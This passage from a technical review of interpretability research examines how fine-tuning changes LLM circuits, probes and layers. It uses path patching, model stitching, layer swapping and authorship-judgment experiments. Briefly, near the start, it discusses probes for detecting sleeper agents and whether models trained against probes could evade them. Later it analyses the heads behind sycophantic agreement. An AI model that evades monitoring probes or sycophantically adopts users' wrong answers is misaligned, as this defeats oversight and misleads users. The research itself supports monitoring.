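Some probes keep working through much more training than this. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would get a task right. One trained on Apertus-8B at step 400,000 of pretraining still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. The paper attributes this to the architecture rather than the particular weights, but both checkpoints come from the same run. An earlier finding that Tsatsos cites suggests the run matters, since directions for detecting sleeper agents worked across models with different hidden goals only when the models shared a base.

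Training against the probe itself is a harder case, because a model could learn to avoid the probe without changing what it does. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models against probes for harmfulness and other concepts. Afterwards, a new linear probe trained on new labelled activations still separated harmful from benign examples almost as well as in the original model. The information was still easy to read, but this does not show that the old probe would have kept working.

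## Comparing the circuits for one task before and after fine-tuning

A direction can survive fine-tuning even if the components that write and read it change. Researchers therefore find the circuit that performs a task in the base model and test whether the same circuit performs it in a descendant. The best-known such study concluded that fine-tuning strengthens mechanisms the base model already has. The evidence supports this fairly well for tasks the base model can already do, although descendants seem to use many more components even for those tasks. It is much less clear whether the conclusion holds for tasks at which the base model mostly fails.

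### Finding a circuit by path patching

Researchers search for a circuit by treating the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects a component to a later one that takes its output as input.

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the circuit that LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box. A typical prompt begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", lists seven boxes, and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and a random guess among the seven objects would be correct 14% of the time. The model cannot simply copy a matching phrase, because the list names each object before its box, while the final sentence names the box first.

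To find the circuit, they used path patching. They ran the model on this prompt and on a noise prompt with different boxes, objects and question. Then they ran the original prompt again, but replaced what one component passes to another with its value from the noise run. Each path gets the score

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}},$$

where $p_{\text{org}}$ is the probability of the right object in the original run and $p_{\text{patch}}$ is its probability after patching. If patching a path cuts the probability from 0.6 to 0.45, the path scores −0.25.

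The researchers started with the heads that had the strongest direct effect on the output, then looked for the heads that had the strongest effect on those, and so on backwards through the model. This gave 90 heads, counting a head again if it mattered at a second token position. They dropped heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72 in four groups:

- Five structure readers act at the place where the list mentions the box in question. They collect information about that part of the list.
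- Twenty position detectors act where the question names the box. They pick up this information and represent where the object is in the list.
- Seven position transmitters copy the position to the last token of the prompt.
- Forty value fetchers use the position to find the object, and copy it to the output.

The model mainly looks up the object by its place in the list. Prakash and colleagues showed this by patching heads between prompts about different boxes. For example, one prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross, with a question about the first box, and the patched outputs come from a prompt with another list and a question about the third box. If the heads carry a position, the model should now answer "cross". By this test, 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters carried the position, while all 40 value fetchers carried the object itself. The researchers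 could not determine exactly what the structure readers do.

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output, which removes anything the head computes about the particular prompt. They left all the MLPs in place. A circuit's faithfulness is then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy with only the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}.$$

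In LLaMA-7B, the circuit and the full model both had an accuracy of 0.66, for a faithfulness of 1.00. Random sets of the same number of heads got almost nothing right. But the circuit doesn't fully explain how the model does the task. Removing the seven position transmitters cut the circuit's accuracy to 0.02 but left the full model's at 0.23, so heads outside the circuit can do some of the same work.

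### The same heads in three descendants

Prakash and colleagues then tested this circuit, unchanged, in three models fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user-shared conversations. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems. Goat's training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while FLoat's updated all the weights. The researchers also searched for a new circuit in Goat and tested it in all four models.

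| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only LLaMA's circuit | Faithfulness of LLaMA's circuit | Accuracy with only Goat's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The arithmetic training made the models much better at tracking boxes, and the heads that tracked them in LLaMA still did most of the tracking. Accuracy rose by 16 points, but the old circuit on its own shows only 6 or 7 of them, so more than half of the gain depends on other heads. The old circuit's faithfulness of 0.88 or 0.89 therefore overstates its importance to the improvement.

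The circuits that the researchers found afresh in Goat and FLoat have 175 heads each. They describe these as roughly a superset of LLaMA's circuit, but only 54 of LLaMA's 72 heads reappear in the same group. The circuits differ in size partly because the researchers started with 90 candidate heads in LLaMA and 200 in each of the arithmetic models. They had to choose these numbers themselves because path patching ranks heads without giving a cut-off.

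At least some of the hundred additional heads could already help with the task before fine-tuning. Goat's circuit scores 0.77 in the original LLaMA model, higher than the full LLaMA model, so some heads outside the circuit were probably interfering. FLoat's circuit scores only 0.69 in LLaMA. The arithmetic models do seem to use more heads for this task than LLaMA does, but many of those heads may have been usable before fine-tuning.

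### Where the improvement comes from

To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They give the same prompt to LLaMA and either Goat or FLoat, then replace the outputs of certain heads in LLaMA with those from the same heads in the other model.

Patching the position transmitters raised LLaMA's accuracy well above its usual level, and patching the value fetchers raised it to the fine-tuned model's level. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved the information about the object's position, which helps the value fetchers find the right object and represent it more clearly.

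The value fetchers are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they are the last step and their outputs contain the answer. Copying those outputs from a better model copies its better answers, whichever step improved. The position transmitters are more informative because LLaMA's own value fetchers had to use the patched information. Their success is also good evidence that the two models represent position in much the same way. By contrast, patches from a post-trained model into its base often failed in Du and colleagues' work on factual statements.

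### Tasks the base model mostly fails

LLaMA-7B was already right two thirds of the time on the box task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that tasks the base model already does well make fine-tuning seem to change the model less than it does. They instead fine-tuned directly on arithmetic tasks that the base model did badly. For Pythia-1.4B, updating all the weights raised accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, from 16% to 92% on continuing number sequences, and from 19% to 91% on least common multiples.

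A model of this size has far too many edges to patch one at a time. Wang and colleagues therefore used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every edge from gradients (how much the loss changes for a tiny change in an activation). They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with the plus sign changed to a minus, and scored each edge $E$ as

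$$\Delta L(E) \approx \left| \left(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}\right)^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L(x) \right|.$$

Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations on the two prompts. The sum averages the gradient of the loss $L$ over $m$ steps between them (five in this study) because the gradient at a single point can be near zero even for an important edge. The circuit consists of the top 5% of edges.

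They found a new circuit at each checkpoint during fine-tuning and measured how much it changed from one to the next:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n}{n\,N}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of nodes (or edges) that enter or leave the circuit in the $i$-th step from one checkpoint to the next, $n$ is the number of steps, and $N$ is the number of nodes (or edges) in the initial circuit. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 200 enter or leave at each step, the change rate for edges is 20%. On the three tasks in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. The connections between components changed a lot, mostly in the middle layers, while the components themselves stayed fairly similar. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits by rewiring. They found the same pattern with several fine-tuning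 methods and in two larger models, of 2.7 and 6.7 billion weights.

Part of this gap comes from the counting method. The circuits were built by selecting edges, so a node stays in the circuit as long as it keeps any edge, and edges should change more than nodes in almost any comparison. The change rate also adds up the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so an edge that leaves the circuit and then returns counts twice, even though it is in both the first and final circuits. The study does not report how much the circuit varies between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed, which would show how much of the rewiring is incidental.

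It is also unclear what a circuit for a task represents when the model gets that task wrong four times out of five. Faithfulness here measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, including its mistakes. The base model's circuits were at least stable, because when Wang and colleagues altered part of the data and searched again, the edges they found matched the original ones much more closely than in a randomly initialised model.

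The best evidence that the edge changes matter comes from an experiment that used them to guide fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with LoRA, giving more trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked five layers at random. On number sequences it was 92.2%, compared with 81.7%. On multiplication and division the difference was only half a percentage point.

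The findings of Prakash and colleagues and Wang and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Prakash and colleagues studied a model whose training on arithmetic improved box tracking as a side effect, so the training did little to favor mechanisms specific to boxes, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on the very task they tested. Their methods also detect different kinds of change. When Prakash and colleagues tested LLaMA's circuit in Goat, they kept its 72 heads and every connection between them, so the faithfulness score could have stayed just as high even if fine-tuning had rewired those heads. Their separate tests of what information each group of heads carries make a drastic rewiring unlikely, but they did not count changes in edges, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the surviving components kept their roles. It is quite possible that the components survive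 and keep their rough roles while many of the weaker connections change.

### Old skills behind new behaviour

Researchers rarely know exactly which skills a real language model had before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building small models with known skills in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They compiled some from a program and trained others on artificial strings of letters.

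In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues took a model that had learned mostly to count the letter *a* in a string and fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get every answer right by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one. They call a small change on top of an old skill a wrapper. If $f$ is the old skill and $g$ is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$.

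Several tests suggested that the models had learned such a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*'s and damaged the new skill. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the activations. In the compiled models, the attention heads still attended to the *a*'s.

The researchers also retrained the models on the original task, counting *a*'s. When pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting *b*'s, the original skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. When it had included very little, the case in which they had found the wrappers, the skill took about 3,000 steps to return. A comparison model without this history needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*'s, and succeeded only with a higher learning rate. So the wrapped skill returned faster than the comparison model learned it, but the difference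 in steps is fairly modest.

They found a clearer difference in models that write children's stories, which they fine-tuned in several ways to stop writing plot twists. After one kind of fine-tuning, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same as for a control model whose pretraining data had contained none, so the two models seemed equally incapable. But after 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model wrote a twist in 56% of its stories and the control model in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%.

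This is good evidence that a skill can disappear from a model's outputs and remain largely intact inside it, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning always works this way. The wrapper was clearest when the data contained a shortcut that made the old skill useful. At the higher learning rate (a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth), the probe sometimes recovered the old count less well, and the compiled model's attention could change when there was no shortcut. Heavier training may therefore alter the old skill itself.

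Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar result in GPT-2 medium, a real but small language model. They studied how preference training stops it from writing toxic text. An MLP can be written as a sum over its neurons,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it fires, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. The function $\sigma$ turns the match between $x$ and $k_i$ into a weight on $v_i$. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 value vectors most similar to it. Many of them made insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.31.

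Direct preference optimisation on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations then lowered the model's toxicity score to 0.21. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99, but neither did any other weights in the model, so this alone means little. More importantly, the neurons fired less, because training had shifted the residual stream slightly and it no longer matched their keys as well.

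This shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of their value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. But an inactive GPT-2 neuron still has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of what it adds to the residual stream, so thousands of inactive neurons together push the stream away from the toxic keys.

Training had bypassed the toxic components without removing them, and Lee and colleagues restored the old behaviour. In terms of the four kinds of persistence, the directions stayed the same but fired on different occasions. Galichin and colleagues later reported similar feature drift.

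Lee and colleagues found changes spread across the network, whereas Jain and colleagues could undo the changes they found by removing a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest, though neither study tested this, that their changes were spread out because preference training penalises the model for straying far from its original predictions, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

### What instruction tuning amplifies

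More recent studies compare base models with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions, though the models still have no more than 8 billion weights. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of fine-tuning changing one part of a mechanism and leaving another unchanged.

They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a few "opinion heads" in the first half of the network bring the user's suggestion to the last token. Answer-retrieval heads in later layers then fetch an answer, and the suggestion biases which one they fetch. To measure a head's role, the researchers took its output from a run without the suggestion, patched it into the run with the suggestion, and computed

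$$\text{effect} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}.$$

$\Delta$ is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the suggested one. It is computed for the patched run, the run with the suggestion (target) and the run without it (plain). An effect of 1 means that patching this one head fully restores the original answer. For the retrieval heads, the target run swapped the letters of two options instead of adding a suggestion, so the right answer changed from D to B, for example.

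They repeated this in the base model and compared the ten strongest heads of each kind:

| | Opinion heads | Answer-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top ten in both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of Instruct effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, Instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 |

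The base model already contains both the heads that retrieve answers and the heads that carry a user's opinion. Instruction tuning left answer retrieval almost unchanged, but the strongest opinion heads had more than twice as much effect after tuning as before. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the components that carry a user's opinion. Researchers have proposed similar accounts of other behaviour, including backtracking in reasoning models.

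"Amplifies" here means that these heads account for a larger share of the total shift in the answer in the Instruct model. The shift itself may not be larger. The doubling also applies to the ten heads that are strongest in the Instruct model, which favours finding an increase. The slope across all the early heads is only 1.33. Only the Instruct model had a chat template, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the retrieval heads barely changed even though the template was there for them too.

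Grammar circuits seem about as stable as those for answer retrieval. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages, using five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Instruction tuning changed how similar the circuits were across languages only slightly, and in no consistent direction. This is only indirect evidence that the circuits survived, because fine-tuning could have changed them in every language at once without changing how similar they were.

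Following instructions is a harder case because base models are bad at it. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied it in the base, supervised and preference-trained versions of OLMo 2. They used pairs of tasks with the same input but different instructions, such as giving either the comparative or the opposite of an adjective. They patched the activations from the last token of the instruction into a run on the adjective alone. If the model then moved towards the right answer, those activations must have carried the instruction.

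The base model already represented the instructions. A linear probe was over 98% accurate at identifying which task an instruction described, both before and after post-training. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that in the base model, this representation nevertheless does not select the later circuit that carries out the instruction, and that instruction tuning is needed to add this step. If so, fine-tuning here connected an existing representation to the components that could act on it, rather than only strengthening an existing circuit.

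There is less evidence for this missing step than for the representations. It comes from tracing which heads lie on influential paths through the network, which was possible only for the model with 1 billion weights. In the adjective task with opposites, for example, the most effective combinations of layers mostly included one of the last two layers in the post-trained models and one of the first two in the base model. The difference is real, but it could also mean that the base model selects circuits differently, or just less reliably.

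Their patching results also point to a problem with other circuit comparisons. Patching the instruction's activations at two layers together often helped much more than patching each separately would suggest. For a question about whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 together had a large effect, while patching them separately had a much smaller one. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues scored heads or edges one at a time, which can miss components that matter only in combination. If fine-tuning makes a model rely more on such combinations, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues suspect, these methods would tend to miss part of what it changed. Later layers may also come to depend on changes in earlier ones, which comparing heads separately would not reveal.

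## Swapping layers and internal states between base and descendant

Researchers build hybrids that take some layers or internal states from the base model and the rest from its descendant, to test whether the descendant's later layers depend on changes in its earlier ones. These experiments suggest that descendants of the same base differ a lot in how much their late layers rely on their own early ones, and that fine-tuning can improve or damage a model's answers while changing little of what a probe can read from the text.

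### Joining the layers of two models

Model stitching feeds the output of one network's first layers into the remaining layers of another. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured how much worse a network $A$ performs when another network $B$ supplies its first $\ell$ layers:

$$\text{stitching penalty} = \min_s \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(A).$$

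Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $s$ is a simple trained adapter between the two parts. Separately trained networks need the adapter because they may compute the same features with their neurons in a different order.

Comparing features shows whether two models represent similar things, while stitching tests whether one model's layers can use the other's activations. If $B$'s activations contained a thousand extra random numbers, most similarity measures would fall, but the stitched network could ignore the extra numbers. Stitching can also work in one direction and fail in the other, as patching did in Du and colleagues' work on facts.

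However, the adapter can make successful stitching misleading. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched even clustered random noise into trained image classifiers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that adapters trained on the task can produce activations far from those the receiving layers normally get.

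Swapping layers or activations between a base model and its descendant usually requires no adapter, because their activation spaces share coordinates. A working hybrid is therefore stronger evidence that the two models are compatible than it would be if an adapter had been trained to make it work. But the receiving layers may still get combinations of activations that neither original model would produce.

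In an informal example, Dumas and colleagues progressively replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with those of its chat version. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's directness. Early in the replacement, it answered "Who trained you?" by naming ChatGPT and OpenAI. It correctly named Gemma and Google only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25.

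They guess that the chat layers represented the speaker as a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned this into the name of the chatbot most familiar from pretraining. That is plausible, but they don't say how the unmodified base model answered. If it also named ChatGPT, the chat layers may have had little effect on the answer.

### Four combinations of early state and late layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used hybrids of a base model $B$ and a descendant $D$ to measure how much the descendant's late layers depend on its early ones. Zhou cut both models at the same depth. $U_B$ and $U_D$ are the residual streams that reach the cut, and $L_B$ and $L_D$ are the layers after it.

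Both models continue the same prompt, always choosing the most probable token, until they disagree. Zhou then runs all four combinations of early state and late layers at that position and scores each by

$$Y(U, L) = \mathrm{logit}(t^+) - \mathrm{logit}(t^-),$$

where $t^+$ is the descendant's token and $t^-$ is the base model's. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The effect of switching to the descendant's late layers is

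$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)$$

on the base model's state and

$$\Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)$$

on the descendant's own. The difference,

$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B,$$

is the interaction. It is near zero if the late layers have the same effect on either state, and positive if they have more effect on their own.

Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Given the base model's early state, the tuned late layers raised the logit of the tuned model's token relative to the base model's by 0.759 on average, which roughly doubled its odds. Given the tuned model's own early state, they raised it by 2.439, which multiplied the odds by about 11. The difference between the two, called the interaction, was 1.680, so more than two thirds of the late layers' effect depended on the changed early state. The interaction was positive in all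 five pairs, from 1.25 for Llama to 2.53 for Mistral.

The interaction was also positive for every cut Zhou made between 40% of the depth and the final layer. Correcting for a possible rotation between the two models' activations made almost no difference. But the figures cover only positions where the models choose different tokens, so they provide little evidence about the many positions where the models agree. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first disagreement.

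A large $C$ shows that the early and late changes work together, but not which came first. Rearranging the formula shows that $C$ also measures how much the effect of the early changes depends on the late ones.

Behavioural tests of crosscoders start from base activations run through the chat model's late layers. This is the combination $(U_B, L_D)$, in which the late layers lose much of their effect.

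### Seven descendants of one Llama model

Zhou then compared seven released descendants of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,400 prompts, cutting each at layer 19 of 32.

| Descendant | Interaction $C$ (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tülu 3, supervised only | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | +1.39 |
| Meta Instruct | +1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | +1.65 |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | +1.73 |
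| Tülu 3, final | +2.20 |

OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, is the most surprising case. On maths prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when given the base model's state and 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own. Fine-tuning produced a large late-layer change that works just as well on the output of the base model's early layers.

Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers may already supply what OpenMath2's late layers need for mathematics. This can't be true of all mathematical training, since the descendant trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning has a large positive interaction. Further training doesn't always produce a large positive interaction, either. Zhou trained two more descendants on ordinary code and biomedical text. Both got better at predicting text in their domain, but their interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and +0.018.

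The developers used different data, methods and amounts of training, so the table can't show which of these matters. The tokens where a descendant's predictions differ from the base's also vary between descendants, which may explain some of the spread.

### The same responses with a different cue

To isolate one cause, Zhou trained pairs of descendants to produce identical responses. Each problem had four versions of the response: the plain answer, the answer in JSON, the answer in XML and the answer spelled backwards. One descendant in each pair learned to choose the version according to ordinary instructions, and the other according to made-up codes such as "DAX", which meant nothing to the base model. Both were trained on the same problems with the same settings.

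Both descendants learned to use the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. But the codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three training seeds. The interaction rose in all six comparisons.

This is good evidence that descendants of one base can organise the same behaviour differently, even when they learn from the same responses. Zhou suggests that an ordinary instruction already puts the base model into a state that the late layers can use, whereas a new code requires the early layers to learn what it means. This explanation makes the direction of the result unsurprising, but its size is still informative.

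The absolute values are harder to interpret. On Llama, the interaction was between −3.8 and −6.2 with ordinary instructions. With codes, it was still about −2.5 for two of the three seeds. A negative value might mean that the early and late changes partly duplicate each other, so the late changes add less once the early layers have changed.

### Swapping layers between siblings

Layers from one descendant may work in another even if both models have moved away from the base. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately in six languages, using about 10 billion tokens of written reasoning for each. They then replaced the other models' middle layers with those of the English model, without an adapter.

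For French, replacing layers 13 to 22 raised the average score on five benchmarks from 72.4% to 74.7%, and the model still reasoned in French. A model that read and answered in French but reasoned in English scored 75.0%, so the swap closed 89% of the gap. It closed all of the gap for Spanish, 83% for German, 60% for Swahili and 27% for Chinese. Using layers from the German or Chinese model instead did not improve the French model. When the swapped section extended past layer 22, the French model no longer reasoned reliably in French.

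Fine-tuning changed the weights of these middle layers in similar ways in all six languages, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 between the changes, which probably helps explain why the layers are interchangeable. The models were also fine-tuned on translations of the same examples, so layers might be less interchangeable between models fine-tuned from the same base on unrelated data.

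An earlier paper, *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), conjectured that models with longer fine-tuning would need averaged layers as a buffer where swapped layers meet the original ones. The Qwen models worked without this buffer even after training on 10 billion tokens, a large amount for this literature.

### Swapping the memory of earlier tokens

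Researchers can also divide the work between two models by token position. When a transformer generates a new token, its attention reads stored vectors, called keys and values, for all earlier tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had one model process the prompt and another generate the answer from the first model's stored vectors. Their "base" models were already instruction-tuned, and Loos and Eberle fine-tuned them further on 12 narrow tasks using small sets of added weights.

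Habits such as always replying in German transferred with the stored vectors. When the original model was given the fine-tuned model's vectors for the prompt, it mostly answered in German, and the fine-tuned model largely lost the habit when given the original's vectors. Skills such as extracting records into JSON mostly did not transfer. They depended on the fine-tuned weights being active while the model wrote.

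A likely explanation is that the original model could already write German and needed only a signal to do so, but lacked part of the skill for the other tasks. Much of the signal was at a few positions in the system prompt and the chat template, which fits the crosscoder findings about template tokens. But models relied less on the stored vectors when they were fine-tuned at higher learning rates or had all their weights trained, so the division may be less clear in ordinary chat models.

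### Authorship: present in the activations, misused in the answers

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used hybrids to test whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer (the readout). It covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. Each model judged whether a human or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

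Laubrock scored each answer by the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", then measured how well these scores separated the two kinds of text:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUROC}).$$

The AUROC treats AI texts as the positive examples, and $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, and an AUROC of 0.76 gives a $d'$ of 1. A general preference for answering "human" does not affect $d'$, because it lowers every score equally. A negative value means the model tends to score human texts higher than AI texts.

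Probes found a lot of information about authorship, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers often had a $d'$ near or below zero. For post-trained Qwen3 8B, it was −1.01 on the newspaper segments, an AUROC of about 0.24.

Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that started at chance, this would reduce the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41. $d'$ fell in 14 of 18 combinations of model and text type, but it fell with all three prompt wordings in only 8. Many models gave the same answer to nearly every text, so $d'$ mostly measures small differences in probability that would not change the answer a user sees.

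The models were not failing to use a single "written by AI" feature. A classifier that counted words did about as well as the probes, which means that much of the information was ordinary vocabulary and style. Probes that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments also tended to get the order backwards on the chats, so a model that applies one fixed rule to every text could do well on one kind and worse than chance on another.

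### Where post-training changed the judgment

The developers of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B released a checkpoint after each stage of training. On the textbook summaries, the decline in both models happened during supervised fine-tuning. In Apertus, $d'$ fell from +0.43 to −0.04.

Stitching layers from the two models together suggested that the change in readout was in the early layers, rather than in the last ones as might be expected. An Apertus hybrid with the base model's first 8 layers and the fine-tuned model's other 24 had a $d'$ of +0.59, at least as good as the base model's. A hybrid with the fine-tuned model's first 8 layers and the base model's other 24 had a $d'$ of −0.50.

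Every token passes through these layers, so stitching doesn't show whether the important change is in the processing of the text or of the question about it. Laubrock tested these separately by patching activations at selected positions after layer 16. Swapping the text's activations between the Apertus checkpoints made almost no difference. Swapping the activations of the question that follows the text transferred the whole effect, raising the fine-tuned model to +0.41 and lowering the base model to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

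By the middle of the network, the difference was in the positions that take up information from the text. Consistent with this, probes trained on the base model still worked at the text positions of the post-trained models but lost much of their accuracy at the last token of the prompt. The early text representations also differed in Apertus, where swapping the text activations below layer 14 transferred part of the effect. The same swap transferred none of it in OLMo 2.

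This kind of evidence needs care because a hybrid can score outside the range of its parents, the two models it was built from. One Apertus hybrid scored −0.50, well below both the base and fine-tuned models. Another, with only its first layer from the fine-tuned model, scored +0.73, well above both. Laubrock tested 18 hybrids of each model on the textbook summaries, and 6 from Apertus and 4 from OLMo 2 fell reliably outside their parents' range. The French reasoning model with English middle layers also outscored both its parents on grade-school maths, with 97.4% compared with 92.8% for the French model and 95.7% for the English one.

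Some of these effects must therefore come from combining the two models. Laubrock ran a control on factual judgments, which fine-tuning had hardly changed, and nearly all the hybrids scored within their parents' range. But the models were good at that task, and a small disturbance matters more when scores are near chance. Even a hybrid that stays within its parents' range shows only which weights can transfer a difference to the other model. The computation that produces the difference may happen elsewhere.

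### Negated statements: a repaired answer

Post-training had the opposite effect on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock gave the models 748 pairs of such statements and asked whether each statement was true. The highest measurable $d'$ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
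| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Four of the base models answered poorly even though a probe could separate the statements perfectly, and post-training largely or completely corrected their answers. The Gemma figures are less certain because its base models gave little probability to either "True" or "False".

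Laubrock treats this as information that the base models had but did not use. The perfect probe scores are weaker evidence for that than they look, because every statement in the set contains a negation. A probe trained on the set only has to learn that a matching city and country make the statement false, so it would score perfectly even if the model represented the match but not the negation.

Another of Laubrock's tests suggests this is roughly what happened in two of the models. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements ranked negated statements in the wrong order, with a $d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them in the right order, with a $d'$ of +0.69 and +3.05. So the truthfulness direction that carries over well for simple statements did not yet handle negation in these base models.

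Patching also showed a change in the representation itself. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations for the statement into the base model transferred 82% of the repair. This worked nearly as well when the question came after the statement, so the effect did not depend only on the model processing the statement with the question already in context. In Apertus and two Gemma models, the statement's activations transferred at most 19% to 45% of the repair, depending on the model. By about the middle of all four networks, activations at the positions after the statement carried nearly the whole repair.

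The repair therefore seems to be partly a better readout and partly a better representation, in proportions that vary between models.

### What 2,000 examples can do to a readout

The fine-tuning data may explain why authorship judgments got worse and negation got better. Laubrock found 2,685 requests in OLMo 2's supervised data to judge whether something was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text.

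To test this directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 extra judgments of German news articles. The extra judgments were about who wrote the article, except in one control, where they were about its topic. The table gives the $d'$ of the resulting models' authorship judgments, averaged over three seeds.

| Extra judgments | New articles like those in training | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
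|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Authorship, formal texts labelled "AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
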